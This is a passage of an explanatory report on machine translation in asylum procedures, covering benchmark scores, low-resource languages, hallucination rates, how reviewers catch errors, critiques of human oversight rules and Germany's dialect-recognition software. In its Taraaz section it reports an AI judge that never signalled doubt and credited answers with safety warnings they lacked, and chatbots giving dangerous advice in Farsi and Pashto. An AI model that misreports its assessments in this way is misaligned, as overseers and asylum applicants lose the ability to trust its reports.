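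Human marking is slower but better. For most languages, WMT's raters highlighted each error, labelled it minor or major, and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For two language pairs they used a stricter scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the rater also names the type of error and a formula adds up the penalties. In a common version of MQM, the penalty is one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so changing "I" to "we" carries the same penalty as five clumsy word choices. Neither scheme records whether an asylum decision could depend on the error.

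An average score over many passages can hide a failed translation. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) includes expert scores for 60 AI translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. On four consecutive passages, ChatGPT scored 88.4, 95.7, 97.8 and 0, for an average of about 70.

Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, argues that commercial "good enough" standards are poorly suited to law because a small shift in meaning can change someone's rights. A shop that machine-translates 10,000 product descriptions can accept a few absurd ones, but an asylum applicant has only one statement, and good average accuracy doesn't help her if that statement contains the error.

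### How close the best models come to human translators

The WMT results are also the best evidence that machine translation has become very good. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that included one. The organisers say that their translators were professionals, but that WMT translations do not necessarily go through the checks that a sworn translation does. Raters may also have preferred the software's style.

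The results vary enormously between languages. These are the human raters' scores out of 100 for translations from English, as Kocmi and colleagues report them:

| Into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 |
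| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Not rated | 7.7 |

The Bhojpuri result is the most encouraging in the table. Tens of millions of people in India and Nepal speak Bhojpuri, but it has little digital text, so it resembles Pashto more than Icelandic does. If Gemini 2.5 Pro could match a professional translator in Bhojpuri, a shortage of text does not always lead to bad translation.

In the Maasai row, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translator scored 9.6, so a machine translator can be "as good as a human" and still score very low. The four raters hardly agreed (their scores had a correlation of 0.17), so the numbers may reflect the raters more than the translations.

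The choice of model also matters. In Icelandic, about 30 points separated Gemini 2.5 Pro from Claude 4, and in Egyptian Arabic the order of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed. Someone who pastes a statement into whichever chatbot is on her phone has no practical way of knowing about these differences. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these models, and the newer ones probably do better. But a new model's results in Icelandic or Bhojpuri would still be weak evidence of how well it reads Pashto.

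Speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because the systems received automatic transcripts that already contained mistakes. In Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. Carlos, who dictated his asylum form in Portuguese, depended on both automatic transcription and machine translation.

None of the 16 pairs went into English, and that direction may not be easier. The models have seen a lot of English, and older research on invented content suggests they translate into it better. But in Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), human raters gave the company's largest TranslateGemma model 1.8 error points for English to Italian and 13.4 for Japanese to English, the only one of the ten pairs that went into English. The two scores come from different texts and raters, so they don't measure the difference exactly.

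### Pashto, Dari, Sorani Kurdish, Tigrinya, Haitian Creole and the Mayan languages

None of these languages was among the 16 that WMT's raters scored in 2025, and none is in the 23 language pairs listed for WMT (2026). The 2026 list does include Ladin and Ligurian, two regional languages of Italy. WMT thanks a Ladin cultural institute and the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage for sponsoring test translations and human evaluation, which suggests that a small language can get onto the list through sponsorship. Pashto has far more speakers but no such sponsor. A separate WMT task covers creole languages.

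The main translation tools accept most of these languages. Google Translate has offered Haitian Creole and Pashto for years. It added Sorani Kurdish and Tigrinya in 2022, then Dari and the Mayan languages Mam and Q'eqchi' in 2024, though not K'iche'. A language's inclusion is little evidence that the tool translates it well. Google said it built the 2022 additions using only text in each language, without translated examples. Chatbots have no language menu and will usually try to translate whatever a user pastes in.

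Developers often fill the gap with FLORES, a set of the same sentences in about 200 languages, including Pashto, Dari, Sorani, Tigrinya and Haitian Creole. FLORES scores can overstate how well a model would translate an asylum seeker's account, for two reasons. The sentences come from English web pages, so the Pashto is already a translation and is probably easier to turn back into English than a farmer's own account. A model may also have been trained on the test sentences. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines Bloomz, which was trained on FLORES. Because every language version contains the same sentences, a model that has memorised the English can reproduce it when given the Pashto, even if it translates other Pashto text poorly.

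Of the six languages, Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has the clearest result. In *MaTIAS*, De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates notices for residents of asylum reception centres. They installed a prototype in seven Belgian centres and had its translations evaluated twice. Quality differed considerably between languages, and they judged the Tigrinya translations too poor to use. An account of torture is much harder to translate than a notice about laundry times or a doctor's visit, although this test, too, covered translation into the applicant's language, not out of it.

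Part of the reason is the lack of training data. According to the survey *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), most Tigrinya translation studies had trained systems on fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs, and mistranslations and omissions remained frequent. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) offers a larger test set of 4,000 sentences, but 1,500 are religious and the rest come from news, health guides and school textbooks, so the results would be of little use to an asylum office.

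Dates should be tested separately because officials compare them. *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (2026) tested six models from three leading companies on writing out 100 numbers in Tigrinya words, including 10 dates and 10 times. The models handled simple numbers and currency moderately well but did significantly worse on the other categories, and GPT-5 Mini got almost everything wrong. The results suggest that the models have a weak command of Tigrinya numbers, although the test did not measure translation and counted any deviation from the expected spelling as a failure. Ethiopia's calendar adds another source of error because it runs seven or eight years behind the Western one. A literal translation of a correct Ethiopian date can therefore make an arrest appear years too early, a mistake that careless human translators can also make.

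Sorani, also called Central Kurdish, has nearly 8 million speakers. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) identifies inconsistent spelling as a difficulty, in addition to the lack of data. A model may treat two spellings of one word as different words and learn less about each. The researchers built a collection of about 170 hours of English talks with Sorani translations, which is again data for translating from English. IWSLT, an evaluation campaign for speech translation, has a task that goes from spoken Sorani to English text, the direction needed in an asylum interview.

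*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Pashto gets a 1 on a scale of digital resources from 0 to 5. Dari is in a better position because a model can draw on the much larger amount of Persian text from Iran, but how well this carries over is uncertain. In *One Language, Three of Its Voices*, Arnob and Mahi (2026) tested five openly available models on Iranian Persian, Dari and Tajik, and they call the models' robustness across these variants under-explored. A test in Iranian Persian would miss the kind of problem raised in Section 2's complaint about Dari words for relatives.

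*PersianMedQA* (2025) translated Persian medical exam questions into English, the direction relevant here, using Google Translate, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A medical expert found both language models more accurate than Google Translate. This supports the view that people who relied on a translation app in 2020 could get better results today, at least with clearly written Persian. However, this was one expert's opinion, and exam questions are much tidier than a frightened person's account.

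Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026), in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, tested a way to improve translation in the weaker languages. Before a model translates a sentence, the software looks for similar sentences that someone has already translated and adds them to the model's instructions. This helped most in low-resource languages. A dedicated translation engine that adapts to earlier translations still did better overall, but Gemini Pro beat it in 6 of 14 languages. The method suits reception centres, which repeatedly send out similar notices. It would help less with testimony, because the sentences that matter there are new.

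The evidence is thinnest for Haitian Creole and the Mayan languages. WMT's general comparisons include no human scores for them, and good results in Spanish or French would be weak evidence of how well they are translated. Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French but has a very different grammar. There are about 30 Mayan languages, and software that can translate Q'eqchi' can't necessarily translate K'iche'.

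Idioms remain difficult even for recent models. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), three native speakers rated translations of figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic from 1 to 5. They gave Atlas-Chat 27B, an open model built for Moroccan Arabic, an average of 3.32 and ranked it above Anthropic's much more widely used Claude Sonnet 4.6. An AI judge reversed the order, so a Moroccan applicant who relied on its ranking, or on the better-known name, would have chosen the model that native speakers ranked lower.

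### The Taraaz study

One project did use questions that refugees ask, but it tested chatbots' answers to them, not translations of testimony. Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies the effects of technology on human rights, worked on it in 2025 with Respond Crisis Translation, the translators' collective behind the three American cases.

Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) started from 120 expert prompts on matters such as healthcare, asylum procedures, school enrolment and digital surveillance. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered in English and in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish, and eight linguists made 655 evaluations of the answers. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, every model's answers were less accurate, specific, practical and empathetic in the other languages than in English. The gap was widest in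 Sorani and Pashto, and a Sorani linguist described some output as "complete nonsense".

Some fluent answers were dangerous. One Farsi answer about a political refugee recommended contacting the Iranian embassy. In another prompt, an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss could not see a doctor. The models always listed herbal remedies in every language but English. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to do so, explained that the symptoms were serious and advised professional care.

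The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models under test, assess the same answers, so some of the answers it judged were its own. It never chose "unsure" when rating fairness in the 655 evaluations, although the linguists often did. It found disparities in tone and empathy in 159 evaluations (roughly 24 per cent), while the linguists found them in 241 (roughly 37 per cent). The totals do not show how many of these cases overlap, so Gemini may have missed more than 82 of the cases the linguists found and flagged others that they had passed. In several instances it credited an answer with a safety warning that the answer did not contain.

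The collective's article sometimes calls the answers "MT outputs" and concludes that skilled linguists should review AI translations. That may be good advice, but the 655 evaluations did not test it, because they covered answers to questions rather than translations. Answering a question in Pashto requires a model to write Pashto and know something about asylum or medicine, while translating a Pashto statement requires it to read Pashto and write English. A model can be better at one task than the other. The study is more relevant to applicants who ask a chatbot what a refusal letter means or what to do next, since that is almost exactly what the researchers tested, although the three models are now old.

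The AI judge's results matter for translation too, because developers increasingly use such judges to score it. If a judge's output never indicates doubt, an asylum authority could receive a reassuring score for Sorani translations even where a Sorani speaker would have asked what a sentence meant.

### Where the 33 to 60 per cent hallucination figure comes from

In translation, *hallucination* usually means output that the source text doesn't support, such as an invented detail or an endlessly repeated phrase. Voss (November 2026) wrote in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* that large language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33 and nearly 60 per cent, and attributed the figure to Alibaba researchers. This is unlikely to be the ordinary rate, because it would make the models unusable even for simple everyday translation.

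The figure comes from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from Tianjin University and Alibaba. The team collected 4.07 million English sentences with translations into 11 widely used languages and had four commercial models translate all of them, which produced about 16 million new translations. Three AI judges looked for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked the suspicious cases. The researchers kept 5,435 confirmed hallucinations and gave their English source texts to 17 models. Most of the models hallucinated on between 33 and 58 per cent of these texts, and one small model did so on 84 per cent.

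The test consisted entirely of sentences on which a leading model had already failed, so error rates on it can't be taken as the rates for translation in general. Wu and colleagues were open about this selection. They wanted a test hard enough to tell good models apart, because leading models had hallucination rates of about zero on older tests.

The same paper's results for the original millions of sentences are a much better guide to ordinary use. The hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24 per cent, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. Across all the translations, the 5,435 confirmed cases amount to about one in 3,000. The true rate may be higher, because the AI judges will have missed some cases, but it is far below one in three. These figures are for translation from English into languages with plenty of available text, so the rate for Pashto could be higher.

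Hallucinations also differ in how easily a reader can spot them. About two thirds of those by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese, which an English-speaking official would notice at once. Repetition is just as obvious, and *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it made up 60 to 80 per cent of the hallucinations in its sample. Plausible additions are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the source mentions getting a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation adds that the speaker bought it on Tmall, a shopping site. An invented place or date in an asylum statement would look equally natural.

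Earlier research gives some reason to think that hallucinations are less common when statements are translated into English. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) covers more than 100 translation directions. According to the summary in Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination*, hallucinations were more common in translations out of English and into low-resource languages. The models have changed completely since then, so the pattern may have changed too.

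A low hallucination rate would not have protected the Afghan woman or the woman who fled her father, because Wu and colleagues counted only untranslated text, text in the wrong language, repetition and invented additions. Changing "I" to "we" and choosing the wrong meaning of *mi jefe* are ordinary mistranslations, which a model could make regularly even with a hallucination rate of zero.

### What an error rate means for a whole statement

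The rate that matters for an applicant is the share of sentences with a critical error, which none of these tests measured for any of the six languages. It is still possible to work out how low it would have to be, by extending the earlier REAL ID Act calculation to other rates. For an error rate p and n sentences, again with independent errors, the chance of at least one critical error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

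If the software makes a critical error in 1 per cent of sentences, a 200-sentence statement has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent, so among 1,000 applicants with statements of that length, about 180 would have at least one critical error on file. To bring the chance down to 5 per cent, the rate would have to fall to about one critical error in 3,900 sentences.

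Errors in real translations are not independent, because a model that mistranslates a word for "uncle" once will probably mistranslate it throughout the page. Suppose errors always come in blocks of five sentences, with the same overall rate of 1 per cent. The statement then has 40 blocks, and the chance that at least one is wrong falls to 33 per cent. Fewer applicants are affected, but each has at least five wrong sentences. These may also be consistent with one another, which makes the mistake look more like something the applicant really said.

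WMT's marking gives a very rough idea of how common serious errors are. Kocmi and colleagues report an average of 0.3 major errors per passage in Ukrainian and 1.7 in Icelandic, for English passages of about 110 words. At those rates, a 3,000-word statement would contain about 8 major errors in Ukrainian and 46 in Icelandic. The best models would probably make fewer, because the averages include weak systems and the organisers deliberately chose difficult texts. Many major errors would also not matter to a claim. But a system would have to do far better than these averages before an official could safely treat every sentence as the applicant's own words.

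Existing tests are also too small to show that a system is safe enough. If raters find no critical errors in a random sample of n sentences, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. WMT's raters saw roughly 1,200 English sentences per language. Even if they had found no critical errors, the true rate could be as high as 0.25 per cent, which would mean a 39 per cent chance of a critical error in a 200-sentence statement.

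An asylum authority could run a more useful test at modest cost. It would pick 60 closed Pashto cases at random, translate the original statements with the software it intends to use, and have two bilingual readers check only for changed facts. If none of the 60 contained a critical error, probably fewer than 5 per cent of such statements would contain one, regardless of how the errors cluster. The same readers could also check the human translations already in those files, without knowing which versions were human.

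## Whether a reviewer who cannot read the original can catch an error

Even if an asylum authority knew how often its software made critical errors, someone would still have to find them in each file, usually an official who reads only the English. Researchers have run several experiments on people who had to act on a translation they could not check. The participants were museum visitors, physicians and people paid for a short task. None of the experiments tested asylum officers or used asylum statements, and the languages were mainly Spanish and Chinese, which have far more digital text than Pashto.

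### Museum visitors and a message in Spanish

The experiment closest to an officer's situation took place at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

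The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained one of three kinds of error: clumsy English, a change of meaning that did not affect the choice, or a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages on the floor near a lift. The English version began with "Write" instead of "I stepped on", so a picture of sticky notes on a wall looked like the better match.

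The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error, and the misleading translations did not make their choices significantly less accurate. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. An officer who took Spanish at school probably belongs in this group. The 63 with no Spanish rated none of the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, even where the English was visibly odd, though with so few people in that group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Both the visitors with some Spanish and those with none chose the wrong picture more often when the translation misled them, and the errors did not significantly lower their confidence.

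Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on bad translations mainly because they had no way to judge them, and less because they believed them. Visitors who had chosen wrongly because of a misleading translation were more likely to try comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who knew little Spanish. An officer might read more carefully than the visitors, who had almost nothing at stake. But the visitors found out immediately when they had made a mistake, while an officer usually never finds out.

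### Why fluent text lowers suspicion

A person who struggles with English produces broken sentences, so readers learn to suspect a misunderstanding when they see them and to trust clear sentences. Machine translation can produce clear sentences even when it gets the meaning wrong, so clarity is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy.

Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, collected about 800 dangerous errors that Google Translate made in Arabic tweets about mental health. One writer had not eaten for two days, but the software translated the subject as "he". Another tweet contained a word that usually means "no" but here added emphasis. The software translated it as "don't" and reversed a statement of suicidal intent. It also repeatedly translated a Gulf Arabic word for "want" as "father", so a person who wrote of wanting to die appeared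 to be reporting a father's death.

Each of these English sentences is grammatical, and a reader has no reason to question any of them. In an asylum file, the invented death would also contradict every later mention of the father. The collection does not show how common such errors are, because the researchers looked for translations that hid signs of distress.

### Back-translation

The most familiar check is to translate the output back into the source language and compare it with the original. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that ordinary users often do this by hand, although the method's soundness is still debated.

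One reason to doubt back-translation is that it can reassure people without improving their translations. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers write requests for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, in Czech or Estonian, languages they did not know, using software that offered different combinations of aids. Back-translation alone produced the highest average confidence, 4.15 out of 5, but native speakers found the resulting translations no better.

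Physicians had more success with back-translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. For each sentence, the physicians decided, at first without help, whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Then 35 of them decided again with a back-translation, and the other 30 with a label from software that estimated the translation's quality. Three bilingual physicians had already judged how accurate and risky each translation was.

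These are some of the results, with the share of physicians who decided correctly:

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy drugs to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
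| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was clearly better for the dangerous sentences, but it did not significantly improve the physicians' overall score, which rewarded correct decisions and penalised wrong ones according to how confident they were. Physicians with back-translations did better on bad translations, while those with labels did better on good ones. A likely explanation is that back-translation made physicians warier in general, because translating the text back adds awkward wording of its own. A wary doctor can call an interpreter, but the same wariness may lead an asylum officer to doubt the applicant.

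The physicians also had an advantage over an asylum officer because they could read the original. They compared two English texts, the instruction and its back-translation. To check a Pashto statement this way, someone would have to compare two Pashto texts. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, acknowledge that back-translation would not suit people who know only the language of the translation.

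An officer could instead translate the English into Pashto and back, but this would test only whether the English keeps its meaning through those two translations. If the software has already changed "I hid" to "we hid", the officer will probably get "we hid" again and conclude that the translation is correct. An officer checking the Pashto translation of a refusal letter is in the same position as the physicians, because the original letter is in English.

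The applicant can make better use of back-translation than the officer, because she knows what she said. Yet even an applicant who reads both versions carefully can miss an error, as the *mi jefe* case illustrates:

1. The woman writes *mi jefe*, meaning her father.
2. The software translates it as "my boss".
3. The software translates "my boss" back into Spanish as *mi jefe*.
4. She compares this with what she wrote, and the two are identical.

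Back-translation doesn't reveal the error because one Spanish phrase covers both meanings. The Persian verb *raft* causes the same problem because it can mean "he went" or "she went". If the applicant meant a woman and the software writes "he went", the English still translates back to *raft*, so the mistake doesn't show. Back-translation can reveal a wrong choice only if the applicant's own words distinguish between the alternatives. In Pashto, the change from "I" to "we" would normally show up, at least to someone who reads the language.

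### Quality estimation and highlighted errors

*Quality estimation* software predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. It computes a score from the original and the translation, so the user doesn't need to know either language. That makes it more practical than back-translation for an asylum officer. But these programs usually learn from human ratings of translations, and few such ratings exist for languages such as Tigrinya.

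The physicians saw the score as one of three labels: the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it. Bilingual physicians had found nine translations that posed a moderate or greater risk. The software labelled two of these as consistent, five as keeping most of the meaning, and just two as keeping only some of it. Both high-risk translations were among the five.

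A label such as "most of the meaning" can be accurate and still mislead, because a sentence about two antibiotics may keep nearly all of its meaning and lose the part that matters to the patient. The physicians with labels were worse at spotting harmful errors than those with back-translations, yet they reported more confidence in their aid (2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6).

Highlighting can be more precise because it marks the suspicious words. Zouhar and colleagues tried a version based largely on the probabilities that the translation program assigned to its own words. Its F1 score, a measure of how well it found bad words, was 0.32 with a weaker Czech program but only 0.14 with the best one, whose errors were rarer. A perfect score is 1. They suggest that word probabilities may not contain enough information to reveal the most serious errors, such as wrong numbers and names, which are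 the ones an asylum officer would care about most.

Ki and colleagues tested highlighting against three other aids. They showed 73 English speakers with little Spanish 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance and asked whether each Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual check first. Half were safe, so guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. The participants decided once without help and again with one aid:

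| Aid | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong | Wrong decisions left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every aid except highlighting led to significantly better decisions than no aid. The highlights may have done badly because they marked words in Spanish, which the participants couldn't read. An asylum officer would see highlights on the English text. When the software found nothing to mark, the screen displayed "AI did not detect any errors", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that there were none.

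Even with the best aid, participants got almost a quarter of the decisions wrong, and they were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones. A language model had planted the errors in correct translations, and the researchers chose examples on which bilingual judges largely agreed.

### Questions asked of both versions

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) introduced the method behind the most successful aid in that experiment. A language model lists the facts in the original text, another program discards any that the text contradicts, and a language model writes questions about the rest. It then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong.

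For an English refusal letter, one question might be "When did the attack happen?" If the answer is March 2019 in the letter but May 2019 in the back-translation of the Pashto, the official knows to check the date. This is easier to act on than a score, and a decision can depend on this kind of fact.

In a computer simulation with biomedical texts, Ki and colleagues compared the method's decisions to accept or reject translations with those implied by human error ratings. The decisions matched in 75.75 per cent of cases, against 68.85 per cent for comparing the back-translation directly with the original and 59.57 to 63.77 per cent for conventional quality estimation. Individual scores were less informative than these percentages might suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement between answers was 0.736 for the best-rated translations and 0.688 for those with critical errors,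 so many good and bad translations must have had similar scores.

The method has difficulty detecting small changes of intensity and added details that the original only implies. It could miss a small loss of meaning like the one in "beaten" in one of the British appeals. It also misses the errors that back-translation misses. If the question is "Who hit you?", the answer is *mi jefe* in both the original and the back-translation, so comparing the answers doesn't reveal the error.

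An officer checking an applicant's statement has a harder problem because the original is in Pashto, so the software would need to answer some questions directly from the Pashto. Ki and colleagues used English for both sets of answers partly because question answering across languages had performed worse in their tests.

An officer can also check the translation by questioning the applicant through an interpreter. Asking "Who was with you that night?" checks the pronoun, and asking "What was this man to you?" checks *mi jefe*. This needs no additional software, but it works only if the officer treats a mismatch between the answer and the translated statement as a possible translation error. In the Afghan woman's case, the judge took the mismatch as evidence against her.

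### A second model or a bilingual reader

An officer could also have two programs translate the same Pashto statement into English. Unlike back-translation, this produces two texts that someone who reads only English can compare. If one has "I" and the other "we", the officer knows which sentence to send to a Pashto reader, but not which version is right.

How much a second translation program helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each mistranslates one sentence in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one sentence in 10,000. If half of each program's errors were on phrases that both mistranslate, both would be wrong on one sentence in 200, or about once in a long statement. Shared errors are likely because developers train their programs on similar text. Given *mi jefe*, two programs will probably both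 write "my boss", even when the speaker means "my father".

Asking a second model for its opinion carries a different risk, which is that the reviewer may abandon a correct decision. In the sharing experiment, participants who read a language model's short assessments of the translations changed right decisions to wrong ones more often than any other group, yet they rated the assessments as helpful as the question table. The Taraaz study found that an AI judge can also be overconfident.

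A bilingual reader is the only aid that does not rely on another program to interpret the original. The museum experiment supports using one, although only 36 visitors knew Spanish well and the messages were single sentences. But when Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual people which Spanish translations were safe to share, the five agreed only moderately (0.449 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of that disagreement was probably about how good a translation needs to be. Readers should agree more on a narrower question, such as whether the translation changed any person, date, place or action. The reader also needs to know the applicant's variety of the language, as the *mi jefe* case shows.

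### Ben Green's case against rules that require human oversight

Governments often respond to doubts about software by requiring a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan (2021), examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies of this kind. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that these policies all assume people can reliably catch the software's mistakes, and that most of the evidence is against this.

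Much of that evidence concerns automation bias, which researchers divide into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, an officer might not ask about a sentence because no words were highlighted. In a commission error, a person follows the software despite evidence against it, as when a judge prefers a mistranslated sentence to what the applicant has said in several interviews. Training reduces some of these errors, but studies have found that the bias persists despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

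Green's examples come from real agencies as well as laboratories. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but their changes typically make outcomes worse, for example by detaining people the software recommended for release. Explaining the software's output is a popular remedy, but in some experiments it increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

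Green also concludes from this that an oversight rule can do harm by making a flawed tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk-scoring program called COMPAS at sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the program. Green argues that if the court did not trust the program, a judge's discretion could not fix it. The rule also shifts blame from the people who adopt a tool to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that he admitted was usually wrong.

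The argument applies easily to asylum. An agency could buy translation software, declare that an officer makes every final decision, and blame the officer when a mistranslation leads to a refusal, even though the officer did not choose the software and cannot read Pashto. An officer who has only an English translation has almost no independent information to check it against, whereas the overseers in Green's other examples have at least some. A detective, for instance, can look at the two photographs.

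One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works, as he acknowledges. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by a program that scores families for risk. Another is that automation bias is not universal. In two experiments with predictions about teachers' performance, participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. But they did follow negative predictions more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

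Better design can also help. The aids that physicians and the English speakers used are evidence of this, although many errors remained. Another promising technique, making people reach a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, does not suit translation, because an officer who can't read the statement has nothing to base that decision on.

The most important reply to Green is that a competent Pashto reader can check whether a verb means "I went" or "we went", whereas nobody can check whether a defendant will reoffend. His pessimism about oversight in general is therefore too strong for translation when the reviewer is bilingual, though it seems about right when the reviewer is not. Green also argues that even perfect oversight would help legitimise unjust tools such as facial recognition. That argument is weaker here because an accurate translation usually benefits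 the applicant.

Green wants agencies to justify each tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He does not propose to abolish human oversight or ban all government software. Under his proposal, an asylum authority would have to show that its officers can detect translation errors. To test this, it could plant known errors in old files and count how many the officers find, with and without each aid.

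### Public servants and language software

Xiao and colleagues cite research by Lucas Nunes Vieira, published through Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, which found that public service professionals frequently use translation software at work without formal training. British health workers have used it to explain medicine doses and to enter information in a patient's record. Someone who later reads that record may not know that a machine translated the information unless the original words are there too. These examples show that officials rely on such tools under pressure, but they don't show how many errors the officials catch.

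Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes another kind of language software, a dialect recognition program called DIAS that Germany's federal migration office, the BAMF, has used since 2017. An applicant without reliable identity documents describes a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes. The program compares the recording with statistical models of five Arabic dialects, Dari and Persian, and gives percentages, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. If the result contradicts the applicant's stated origin, the official can ask more pointed questions at the hearing.

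DIAS identifies dialects rather than translating, but it puts officials in a similar position. A caseworker who speaks no Arabic cannot hear whether the program confused two dialects, and its percentages look exact. The 85 per cent Gulf Arabic in the example is one speaker's score. The BAMF separately gives a recognition rate of up to 85 per cent across speakers, and Vallorani (2026), in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence*, reports that the authorities have acknowledged a 15 per cent margin of error.

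With an error rate of that size, most of the people whose claims the program contradicts could be telling the truth. Suppose it tests 1,000 people, 900 of whom are truthful about their origin, and gets 15 per cent of each group wrong. Its results would contradict 135 truthful applicants and 85 untruthful ones. The figure of 900 is invented, and some mistakes would be harmless because the wrong dialect is also spoken in the right country. The error rate could be higher than average for people who come from border regions or have lived in several countries.

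Mark Liberman directs the American consortium that supplied most of the training data for DIAS, the BAMF's dialect recognition software. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, he said he was sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, but stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages. The BAMF stopped using DIAS for Pashto in April 2023.

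Much less is known about what caseworkers do with the scores. The researcher Scheel has analysed DIAS alongside the BAMF's phone searches and transliteration software, and argues that critics should examine how officials and devices produce a decision together. But the BAMF cannot say precisely how it weighs the DIAS result in its decisions. According to Verfassungsblog, the BAMF does not specifically train its staff about automation bias or the tendency to accept advice selectively when it fits a stereotype. Applicants may dispute the result at the hearing, but they cannot find out how the program classified their speech or how much the result counted. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the results were still unpublished as of June 2026.

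## Translation tools used by US immigration officers

Three agencies of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have used machine translation in immigration work. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) guards the borders, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people. Their officers have used it to read refugees' social media posts and talk to people at the border, and since June 2025 they have also used it in immigration interviews.

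### The USCIS manual on social media posts

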